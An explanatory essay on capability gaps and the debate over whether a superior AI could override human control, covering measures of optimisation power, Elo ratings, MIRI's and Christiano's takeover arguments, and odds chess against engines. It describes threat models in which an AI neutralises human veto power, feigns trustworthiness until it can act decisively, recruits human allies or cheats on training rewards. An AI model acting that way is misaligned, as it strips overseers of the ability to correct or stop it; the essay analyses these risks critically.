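# Could a far more capable AI override human control, or make the future safer than people could?

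## What does it mean to steer the future, and how is a capability gap measured?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer system that does work otherwise requiring human thought, such as playing chess, translating a letter or writing a program. AI systems have surpassed the best humans at some narrow tasks, including chess. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have long asked what would happen if a system became much better than people at reaching goals in general. One fear is that people who tried to stop or correct such a system might fail, much as an amateur loses to a grandmaster. There is also hope that it might solve problems that people handle badly, such as war and disease. Both the fear and the hope rest on some notion of what it means to be good at reaching goals, and of how much better one party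 can be than another.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, illustrates the basic idea with a building crew in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the crew rebuilds it in the morning and still produces a house that matches the blueprint. An observer could predict the finished house but not each hammer blow. By contrast, if someone moves one billiard ball a few inches while the others are in motion, the balls will probably come to rest in quite different places.

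The crew is an optimiser, meaning a system that selects actions to bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal. Flint's term "optimizing system" is broader and includes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it starts. The ball is not an optimiser because it doesn't select actions.

### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed in two short posts to measure an optimiser's strength by how small a target it can hit in a space of possibilities. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla. Nearly every way of arranging the car's atoms yields something that is not a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do yield a vehicle yield a worse one. The Corolla is not optimal, since better cars exist, but its designers still had to hit a tiny target among all the possible arrangements.

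To compute it, list all the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimiser's goal. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that the optimiser achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the more impressive the hit. Because these fractions quickly become tiny, Yudkowsky takes the negative logarithm to base 2, which turns them into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

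*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which an optimiser faces eight possible outcomes and gets the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, a fraction of 1/4, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits, since 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576.

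Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so instead of counting them, we usually need the probability that an outcome at least this good would have occurred without an optimiser. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky interprets this figure as how surprised an observer should be by the result if there had been no optimiser, so a highly optimised result is strong evidence that there was one.

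All of this assumes that the observer knows the goal. Any exact sequence of thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so anybody could claim afterwards that some mind wanted the sequence that came up and credit it with 30 bits. *Defining optimization* lists this among the difficult cases for any definition, since one can always declare that a system was aiming at whatever it did. Yudkowsky replies that talk of goals is justified only if it helps with prediction. The observer uses part of the evidence to infer the goal and another part to infer the power, then checks whether the two together predict the rest. They did for Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, whose victory was far easier to predict than its moves.

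### Where the measure gives way

The most serious problem is with the baseline, the estimate of what would have happened without the optimiser. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible baseline must already account for how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is very nearly what we wanted to measure. People also build their own competence into the baseline. Yudkowsky observes that a solution any adult sees at once seems to require no optimisation, though a chimpanzee might never find it. He thinks this is one reason people deny that AI has made progress.

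The count of outcomes is just as unreliable. Suppose a program's goal is to print the smallest number it can, and it prints zero. If the printer accepts ten digits, zero is one of ten billion possible outcomes and scores about 33 bits. If the printer accepts twenty digits, the same zero scores about 66 bits, even though the program has done nothing harder.

The formula also doesn't account for the resources a search uses. A search that tries every possibility in turn will eventually find the best outcome, and it will score as high as a method that finds it in a second. Yudkowsky therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, and reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimisation. By that standard natural selection is stupid, because it took millions of species and vast amounts of time to arrive at designs that engineers are now catching up with. A commenter objected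 that wealth and power also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand, and asked what separates them from intelligence. In a contest over who decides the future, what matters is what a party can bring about with everything it commands, including computers and money, and the undivided figure is closer to that. The divided figure is a better guide to how the party would do if both sides had the same resources.

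A ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one is than another. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives a counterexample in which three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the optimiser. One action secures the middle outcome for certain, while another gives an even chance of the worst and the best. The safe action has the higher expected value, 3 against 2, but it earns only about 0.58 bits, while the gamble averages about 0.79. Comparing the actions by bits therefore favours the worse choice, because the top outcome earns many more bits than the middle one but is worth only slightly more.

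*Optimisation Measures* sets out six formal conditions that a better formula should meet. For instance, it should change smoothly, read zero when expected value has not moved, and always rise when expected value rises. The post proves that any formula meeting all six is just expected value on another scale. Yudkowsky's formula meets three. It fails the zero condition because, with eight equally likely outcomes, a system that does nothing still averages about 1.1 bits by luck. The post also describes an alternative from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, which measures the smallest disturbance to the default course of events that would have produced a result at least as good. His measure gives up the condition that the score of an uncertain action be the average of the scores of its possible results.

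*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) shows that measuring an optimiser's strength also requires choosing when to assess the result. An optimiser that lets things get worse for a year in order to gain later looks weak if assessed during that year, but strong once the gains have arrived.

Yudkowsky offered the measure as an ideal against which to judge rougher ones, and never claimed that anyone could compute exact bits for real problems. It serves that purpose reasonably well because it defines "steering" without referring to consciousness or human-like thought. It supports a statement such as "this system is 40 bits ahead of us" only if the speaker also states the baseline, the list of outcomes and the date.

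Flint replaces improbability with robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance, and how large, a system can absorb and still reach its target. A barrier could stop the ball from rolling to the bottom of the valley, but a robot with the goal of getting it there would lift it over. On this view, people who try to stop an AI system are one more disturbance, so robustness relates more closely to the worry about control than a count of bits does.

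### Two sides and a rating

A capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and the people, or weaker systems, that face or supervise it. Bits compare a result with chance. To compare two parties with each other, the most familiar tool is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If the stronger player leads by d points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

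E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Each 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two expected scores by ten.

| Rating gap (points) | Weaker side's expected score | Stronger side's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 64% |
| 400 | 9% | 91% |
| 800 | 1% | 99% |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A weaker player who scores 36% might win 36 games in a hundred and lose the rest, or might draw 72 and never win. The difference hardly matters in a tournament, but it could matter a great deal in a contest that happens once and in which a draw leaves people in control.

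The rating also applies to only one game, with fixed rules and a particular pool of players, so a single number can mislead. Suppose an AI system leads a human team by 800 points at finding flaws in software and trails it by 400 at judging whom to trust. The average is a lead of 200 points, for which the formula gives the humans an expected score of 24%. But they would score 1% in a contest over software and 91% in a contest over trust. Which side is ahead depends on which contest decides the outcome, and on who gets to choose the contest. A single number also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Evaluators of current AI systems face the same difficulty, since strong results on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

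Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient *cross-domain* optimisation. He included "cross-domain" to account for systems like Deep Blue, which was superb at chess but could do nothing else. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Its abilities may still be uneven, but people would be better at almost nothing. A system can be dangerous, or very useful, well below that level.

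### Ability and target

None of these measures depends on whether the goal is good. With a different blueprint, the building crew would use the same skill to build a different house. Flint calls this property retargetability, and asks how small a change would redirect a system without impairing its ability. Changing a few values in the memory of a robot that moves a vase is enough to make it move the vase elsewhere. Redirecting a tree would require changing the genes in all its cells at once, and no microscopic change will generally redirect a ball in a valley.

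People who speculate about powerful AI often go straight from what a system could do to what it will do, without considering its aims. *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, an Alignment Forum entry, reproduces a 2006 passage in which Yudkowsky mocks this habit. A speaker reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, and concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The objection applies to confident pessimists as much as to optimists. "It could destroy us" and "it could cure every disease" are both statements about ability, and predicting either outcome requires a further premise about aims. How far aims are independent of ability is disputed. One position, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

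How much an AI system could help or harm humanity depends on how capable it is. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky remarks that a system with only a weak power to steer the future could do little of either. The fear that AI will override human control and the hope that it will make the future safer therefore both assume that superior skill would bring great power in the real world, and an argument that it would achieve little weakens both. For example, someone who expects an AI system to end war because it is so much more capable than any government must also accept that governments might be unable to stop it.

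### From Good to Bostrom

Worry about control is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. The classic statement came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park. Good (1965) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* hopefully, claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever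 make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

The condition is odd because it makes people's control depend on advice from the machine they want to control. Good also expected the machines to cause problems. In a 1962 chapter quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he expected them to give useful political and economic advice, and thought they would have to, to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they had caused. By 1998 he was more pessimistic. In a biographical note written for an award, he suspected that "survival" in his famous opening sentence should read "extinction", and he gave international competition as the reason people could not prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat got the note from Good's former assistant and quotes only a few sentences of it, which give hardly any argument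 for the change of mind.

Yudkowsky separated two questions that Good had combined when he asked whether the machine would be docile: how powerful the optimiser was and what it was optimising for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject its best-known treatment. In a brief essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) attributed humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains and added that the civilisation they built had come "for better and worse". His book of the same title, Bostrom (2014), has separate chapters on a superintelligence's motives, how to control it, and what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

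## Why do some expect a large capability gap to defeat human resistance?

The fear that people would lose control of a superintelligence rests on four premises. Its defenders word them differently, but most versions come to this:

1. People build a superintelligence, or many AI systems that together amount to one.
2. It pursues an outcome that people would oppose if they understood it.
3. It gains power faster than people can notice and react.
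4. Once it has won, nobody can undo the result.

If all four hold, the result is a takeover. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, defined the term in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In a takeover, he said, AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. By this definition, people could survive a takeover or not. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die during the transition or soon after, but he would consider a takeover terrible even if nobody died, because people would no longer decide their own future.

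The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods (*The Problem*, 2024).

### Why such a system might exist and come into conflict with people

MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop near human ability. In about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Developers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more processors, whereas human brains could not grow much without a wider birth canal. Go is an easy case, though, because its rules are exact and the result of each game is known quickly. Progress might be slower in work where success takes years to show. But BetaKit (2026), a Canadian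 technology news site, reports that Christiano said in his second lecture that, if progress since 2018 is any indication, the world could within four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

The premise about aims is more disputed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, told *Time* magazine in 2024 that it is a fallacy to think a system will want to take control because it is intelligent. MIRI's argument needs only a system that persistently changes the world in ways that lead to some long-term outcome, with or without anything like human desires. If the task is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall is. Switching the system off or giving it a new goal would also keep the ball from reaching the top, while money, computing power and influence would help, as they do with nearly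 any task. MIRI expects developers to build such systems because persisting through obstacles makes an AI system useful for long projects.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes when this reasoning applies. It considers a capable system that faces someone who can modify it or shut it down, and makes three assumptions: the system treats its goal as settled, it can reach the goal whether or not that person survives and prospers, and it never regards an override as a correction of its own mistakes. Under these assumptions, anything that makes an override less likely helps the system reach its goal, whatever that goal is.

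A system with the goal of human welfare would have no reason to remove people, but it could still make their veto ineffective without hurting anyone. For instance, it could become so useful that nobody dared switch it off. It would be better for the system to take an override as evidence that it has misunderstood its task, because it would then have a reason to leave the veto alone.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, say developers cannot instil that attitude, or any other goal they choose, with present methods. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its conclusion. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, Soares explains that developers grow modern AI systems rather than build them. An automatic process adjusts trillions of numbers until the system performs well. Programmers can usually trace a fault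 in an ordinary program to a piece of code, but when an AI chatbot threatened a reporter, its makers could find no such code to correct.

MIRI adds an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which served that purpose until junk food arrived. The analogy shows that the aims training produces can differ from the training target, but not how much they will differ in an AI system. Developers can test and retrain an AI system and choose its training material, while natural selection could do none of this on purpose.

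Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the debate about aims distracts people from a more basic danger. Many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and conclude that there is no existential risk. In his view, they overlook the power such a system would give people, including those who want to create dangerous technologies. His argument holds even if the premise about aims is false, but the harm he predicts is not an AI takeover.

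### Speed, and a lead that lasts

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that whether the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how far the leader is ahead of its rivals. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If the transition takes a week, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If it takes thirty years, six months hardly matters, and several projects will probably have comparable systems throughout. Someone who expects a slow transition can therefore accept everything else about superintelligence and still doubt that any single system will dominate.

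MIRI expects a far more capable AI to defeat human resistance quickly. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing nearly two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects such a nation to win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. It concedes that thinking ten thousand times faster does not mean inventing ten thousand times faster, because experiments and construction take time. But it argues that good planners need fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do, and that very small machines would allow quicker ones. The argument depends a good deal on how much of the speed advantage would remain after such delays, which is a guess.

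Even a much smaller difference in speed would cause trouble. The physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, illustrates this in *Control Inversion* (2025) with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of the company's staff. Each week for the executive is almost a year for the staff, so by the time the executive has read a report and replied, the company has already made the decision. Aguirre argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The executive would struggle with most of these even if every employee were loyal, so Aguirre thinks a superintelligence would escape meaningful control even if its aims were perfect. He allows that a controllable superintelligence may be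 possible in theory if developers proved its properties mathematically and expanded its abilities gradually.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who had to intervene would need enough information to recognise the danger, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the system. An organisation may have the legal authority and a switch to turn the system off, but still lack a workable means of stopping it because it has no other way to run its essential services. A hospital that depended on an AI system for its drug supply would be in that position.

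For the takeover to last, the winner must also stay ahead. MIRI argues that people would remain a threat to a superintelligence because they could build a second one with different goals, so the first would have a reason to make that impossible. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a gentler path to a similar outcome, in which a superintelligence that governed well could gradually displace human institutions as it proved better at one kind of problem after another. The paper compares this with emergency powers, including those of the Roman dictator, which tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that constrained them weakened.

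Others doubt that the stronger party would go so far. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory, where powerful parties often settle into an arrangement short of conquest. Economists would add the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. MIRI replies that this principle fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it, and points to the horses that people disposed of after the car arrived. People might also end up unneeded, but unlike horses, they can bargain and would start out with property, laws and weapons. An arrangement would be most likely to hold while people could still seriously help or hurt the AI systems. If many AI systems held each other in check, they might reach a stable arrangement that left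 people out.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales uses "power" to mean anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. He treats the more extreme forms of AI empowerment as speculative, and thinks it would take more work to show that radical human disempowerment is likely. That seems right for the premises about speed and permanence, which have received less scrutiny than the one about aims.

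### Predicting the winner but not the moves

MIRI thinks nobody can say in detail how software would defeat a country, as critics often ask, but denies that this weakens its case. An amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can be almost certain of losing, even though he can't predict the moves that will beat him. Anyone who could predict them would play as well as Stockfish. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make the better moves. MIRI considers the world harder to defend than a chessboard because people could anticipate many lines of attack and still miss the one that mattered.

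MIRI is right that being unable to predict an AI's moves is no evidence of safety. Calling good and bad outcomes equally likely because nobody can foresee the details is like saying you have an even chance in the lottery because you will either win or lose. But confidence in Stockfish comes from a long record of games under fixed rules, in which both sides start level. There is no such record for a contest over the world. Nobody knows the rating gap or which abilities would count most, and people would begin with the armies, the power stations and physical access to the computers.

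The argument is also hard to test. If a critic shows that one route to takeover would fail, a defender of the argument can answer that a far more capable AI would find another. But evidence can bear on the size of the capability gap and the strength of each side's starting position.

A contributor to the online discussion *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that nobody has shown that a program trained to win in a narrow domain would try to win in the real world. The reply in the same discussion is that MIRI claimed a superintelligence would be as relentless in the world as the chess program Stockfish is on the board, not that Stockfish itself would try to win in the real world. This clarifies the analogy, but support for the claim still has to come from the argument about aims.

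### Christiano's scenario

According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), Christiano imagines an AI system that takes control of a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies until it has displaced humanity. In his account, the motive could come from training, which rewards AI systems for high scores. Systems sometimes find that cheating is the easiest way to get one, and a much more capable system with the same fault might treat the people who could catch it as the main obstacle. Christiano sees an early version of this pattern in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the code-hosting site Hugging Face, though those agents were not trying to take over.

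In the second lecture he described the advantages that such systems might have. According to BetaKit, he said current AI systems have already proved adept at complex cyberattacks on businesses and governments, and more powerful ones could also run manipulation campaigns, create new weapons, and commandeer robots and other physical infrastructure. These advantages would support each other. For example, a system with no body could use other people's machines or persuade people to act for it.

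The political part of the scenario needs no new technology. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that an AI system could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If a government tried to shut down AI systems by force, people might not know whether AI had caused the trouble or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. Some would probably side with the AI systems, or at least against the government.

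This confusion is one reason Christiano thinks that shutting AI down would be hard. Another is that the first company or country to give up its AI systems would have to compete with others that keep theirs. The people in charge would also need to agree that things had gone wrong, while the system had every opportunity to disrupt their discussions. Even if they managed to pause, Christiano fears that thieves might steal the dangerous system. In his commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi (2026) reports Christiano's view that the leading developers' security is not good enough to prevent this.

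Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes the scenario seriously but lists several ways it could stop. The system might get its high score and have no further use for control. It might decide the attempt was too risky. People might notice the trouble while they could still fix it. He suspects that many people don't believe a local incident could grow until nobody could reverse it, and he considers this a key disagreement. They have some grounds for doubt, because the later stages of the scenario are more speculative than the earlier ones. Hacking and persuasion extend things that AI systems already do, take few resources and can happen out of sight. New weapons and large numbers of robots need factories, materials and time, and people are more likely to see them coming.

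### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

The oldest analogy for a capability gap compares humans with the other apes. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people do. Bostrom attributes this power over other species to our brains. If a modest difference in brains gave humans such power, a larger gap between AI and humans might give AI similar power over us.

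David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher, replies in *Better without AI* (2023) that humans became powerful late and through culture. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Before then, people as clever as us lived as hunters and gatherers, without cities, engines or the power to decide the fate of every other large animal. Humans gained that power as each generation inherited more tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a brilliant mind without that inheritance has little power, and an AI system would also have to build up its power in slow, visible steps.

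The reply weakens the analogy but does not refute it. Chimpanzees have always lived alongside humans and never built up such a stock, so human brains were evidently necessary, even if not sufficient. AI systems also start with much of the inheritance, because developers train them on what people have written. They could add to it quickly if one copy passed on what it learned to millions of others. But some of the inheritance is not in writing, such as factories, armies and habits of working together, and at the start these belong to people. The analogy is also weaker for a reason unrelated to culture, which is that chimpanzees did not design humans and had no chance to test them first.

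The Spanish conquests in the Americas offer a closer comparison, since both sides were human. *Precedents for the unprecedented* argues from history that the stronger party often dictates the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued more specifically in a 2020 essay on Cortés and Pizarro that a small group with modest advantages could take over a whole region.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532.

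Skill helped the Spaniards. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler, while Atahualpa had no warning of what such visitors might do. The Spaniards also had steel weapons, guns and horses, which their opponents had never faced. But when the Aztecs turned on Cortés in 1520, they drove him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox had killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and many of the defeated side helped the Spaniards. Even so, the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

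These conquests are therefore weak evidence about the effects of intelligence, because the two sides were about equally intelligent. They do show that a tiny force can defeat an empire if it has better weapons and information, finds allies among the empire's enemies and benefits from an epidemic. An AI system might acquire some of those advantages, and the role of the allies supports Christiano's worry about recruitment. The cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the expeditions that succeeded. A fair estimate of how often a small, better-equipped force wins would have to include the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their territory for another three centuries.

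### Does power follow intelligence?

Katja Grace, founder of the forecasting project AI Impacts, collected objections to the whole argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). One, which generalises Chapman's point, is that human success comes from groups that share knowledge and divide up work, so an AI system could surpass any single person without surpassing humanity. It would also have to outdo people working together with all their tools, including other AI systems that pursue no goals of their own.

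MIRI's picture of a nation of scientists already contains its reply. Developers can run many copies of an AI system, and those copies can also share knowledge and divide up work. It is unclear whether many copies would outperform human institutions, since nobody has seen AI systems run anything on the scale of a national economy. Even with tools to help them keep up, people would have to read the results and decide what to do, so Aguirre's slow executive would face the same difficulty with a better dashboard.

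Grace also points out that the most intelligent people do not generally run the world. Money, position, reputation, luck and trust also matter a great deal. People give power to those they expect to use it acceptably, so an AI system whose aims they doubted might get less work and less access than a less capable but more reliable one. Defenders of the argument answer that differences in intelligence among people are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, so human careers are little guide to what would happen. They add that a superintelligence could pretend to be trustworthy, and MIRI expects it to behave well until it can strike decisively. The point about small differences is reasonable, but it also means that everyday experience provides no evidence *for* the premise that power follows intelligence, so both sides are extrapolating.

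Her objection about corporations is harder to dismiss. A large company can do things no individual can. It pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and often resists regulation. If a capable agent with somewhat different goals were enough for disaster, companies should have caused one by now. The usual answer is that companies consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing, and who think no faster than regulators do. A company staffed by AI systems would lack those limits. This answer weakens the objection, but it makes the argument depend less on intelligence itself and more on speed, numbers and independence from human help.

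### What the stated probabilities mean

Several prominent people have put a number on their view of the argument. The figures aren't directly comparable because they refer to different events, periods and conditions. Christiano's September estimates come from Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which takes them from the technology site Gizmodo. His other set comes from the November lecture and interview. MIRI quotes both of Hinton's figures. The last row comes from a 2023 AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

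| Who | Probability | Of what | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% in one year, 15% in three | Catastrophic loss of control | None reported |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "More like" 10% than 1% in one year | Loss of control | His overall view |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Significantly above 10% in one year | Loss of control | Full speed, without precautions that slow developers much |
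| Christiano, November 2026 | About 50% | Takeover | Fastest and easiest route of development |
| Hinton | 10% in 20 years | AI wipes out humanity | None stated |
| Hinton, April 2024 | More than 50% | "Existential threat" | None stated |
| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction | No aggressive policy response in the near term |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Median 5% or 10% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Depends on the wording |

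The figures alone don't show whether Christiano's estimate rose in the autumn, because 4% could also count as more like 10% than 1%. But he had certainly become more worried about how fast AI was advancing. He told his interviewer that AI results in mathematics and computer science, and new evidence about the pace of work at the developer Anthropic, had changed his mind in the previous two months. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, a risk above 10% in that year implies that he gives superintelligent systems at least a 30% chance of taking over once they exist.

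News reports sometimes omitted the conditions. The subtitle of Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, exaggerates by having a top researcher say that AI will probably kill most of us. Christiano said that an AI accident was the *most likely* reason that most people in the room would die, but the most likely cause of death can still be improbable. Cancer is the leading cause in Canada, yet it accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths. If AI accidents killed a fifth of the audience and cancer killed a quarter of the rest, the two would kill equal numbers. His remark therefore implies an alarming lifetime risk of about a fifth or more.

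MIRI's figure requires great confidence in every premise. To reach 90% through four steps, each step must have a probability of about 97% on average, assuming that the earlier ones hold. At 80% per step, the conclusion's probability is 41%, and at 50% it is about 6%. MIRI would answer that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and needs only one to work, and that other developers would continue if one stopped. Both points would make the later steps more likely, but they don't make the premise about aims more likely.

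Some people reject such figures altogether. LeCun told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S.". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies depend on, complained in January 2026 that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. On the other side, according to Infobae, Gizmodo observed that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, though it thought it cynical to stop there. Such interests are a reason to check an argument, but they don't show whether it is correct.

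Christiano says that he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to count, so any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". A weather forecaster who says 10% on many days can check whether it rained on about a tenth of them, but nobody can check forecasts of AI takeover that way. Forecasters' records on related questions help a little. Christiano says that his clearest past mistake was to expect slower progress, which is a reason to listen to him about pace but is little evidence of how well he judges who would win.

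The AI Impacts survey shows how unstable such estimates are. Some researchers were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control the systems. Their median answer was 10%, although the second outcome is a special case of the first and cannot be more probable. Estimates that can double when the question gets narrower are too rough to support comparisons between 5% and 15%. The survey does show that many people who build these systems consider the danger real, since between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

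## How much can superior skill win, and where does it stop paying?

In a contest with a superintelligence, people would start with nearly all the resources, so the outcome depends partly on how many resources it takes to make up for a given gap in skill. Chess provides a way to measure this, because a strong player can give a weaker one odds by starting the game without a knight, a rook or even the queen. Chess engines have been too strong for people in ordinary games for more than twenty years, but games at odds can still be close.

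### Chess with missing pieces

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes games against the chess engine Stockfish in which Stockfish started with pieces missing. titotal's estimated rating was about 1100 on the international chess federation (FIDE) scale, against about 3549 for Stockfish. With a gap that wide, the weaker player's expected score in a normal game is less than one in a million. Yet titotal lost only one of ten games when Stockfish started without its queen, and won about half of the few games it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

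titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. Without its queen, Stockfish starts with 30 points against 39, so the human has 30% more. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the count is 18 against 27 and the human has 50% more, while the engine has fewer pieces with which to set traps. An extra rook is harder to exploit because it usually sits in a corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had often won back most of the deficit.

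titotal was answering people who compare humanity to an amateur facing a grandmaster and conclude that resistance is hopeless. An amateur with an extra queen can win, so some lead in resources will defeat any lead in skill. As a matter of principle this still holds. The size of the lead required has changed a great deal since 2023, however, because Stockfish was a poor test of what skill can do from behind.

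Volunteers on the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have since built versions for odds games. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an early post from the project, put the queen-odds version at about 1800 in rapid games on the website Lichess. titotal's rapid rating there was 1600, so titotal's expected score against it would be about 24%, compared with roughly 90% in the games with Stockfish. Later versions are much stronger. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a person needed to be close to International Master level, the title below grandmaster, to break even with an extra queen in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

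The Jerusalem event on 29 November 2025 tested the engine in slow games. Nineteen players competed for prize money, each with 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The engine moved at blitz speed on home computers and played up to twelve games at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. That 71% score against opponents with an average rating of 2166 corresponds to a rating of 2321. The organisers estimated that the engine would break even with players rated higher than that, near 2400, because many of its opponents were young and probably better than their ratings, and because it performed at 2417 against titled players. With only 31 games, luck could have moved any of these estimates by 100 points.

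The five human winners simplified the position into a winning endgame. All five scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, while some players who scored 90% or more lost. An extra rook is usually decisive between masters, but players who had one against this engine still had little room for error.

Early in 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which its engine gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games, so the organiser allowed players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and the only winner was Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700. He lost more games than he won on his first day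 but finished ahead by 20 to 14.

### Why slower games favour people

In Jerusalem the engine won mostly by keeping the position so complicated that the human eventually missed a tactic. A master can usually work out such tactics with enough time, so a slower game helps the human more than the engine, which already finds most of them within a second or two.

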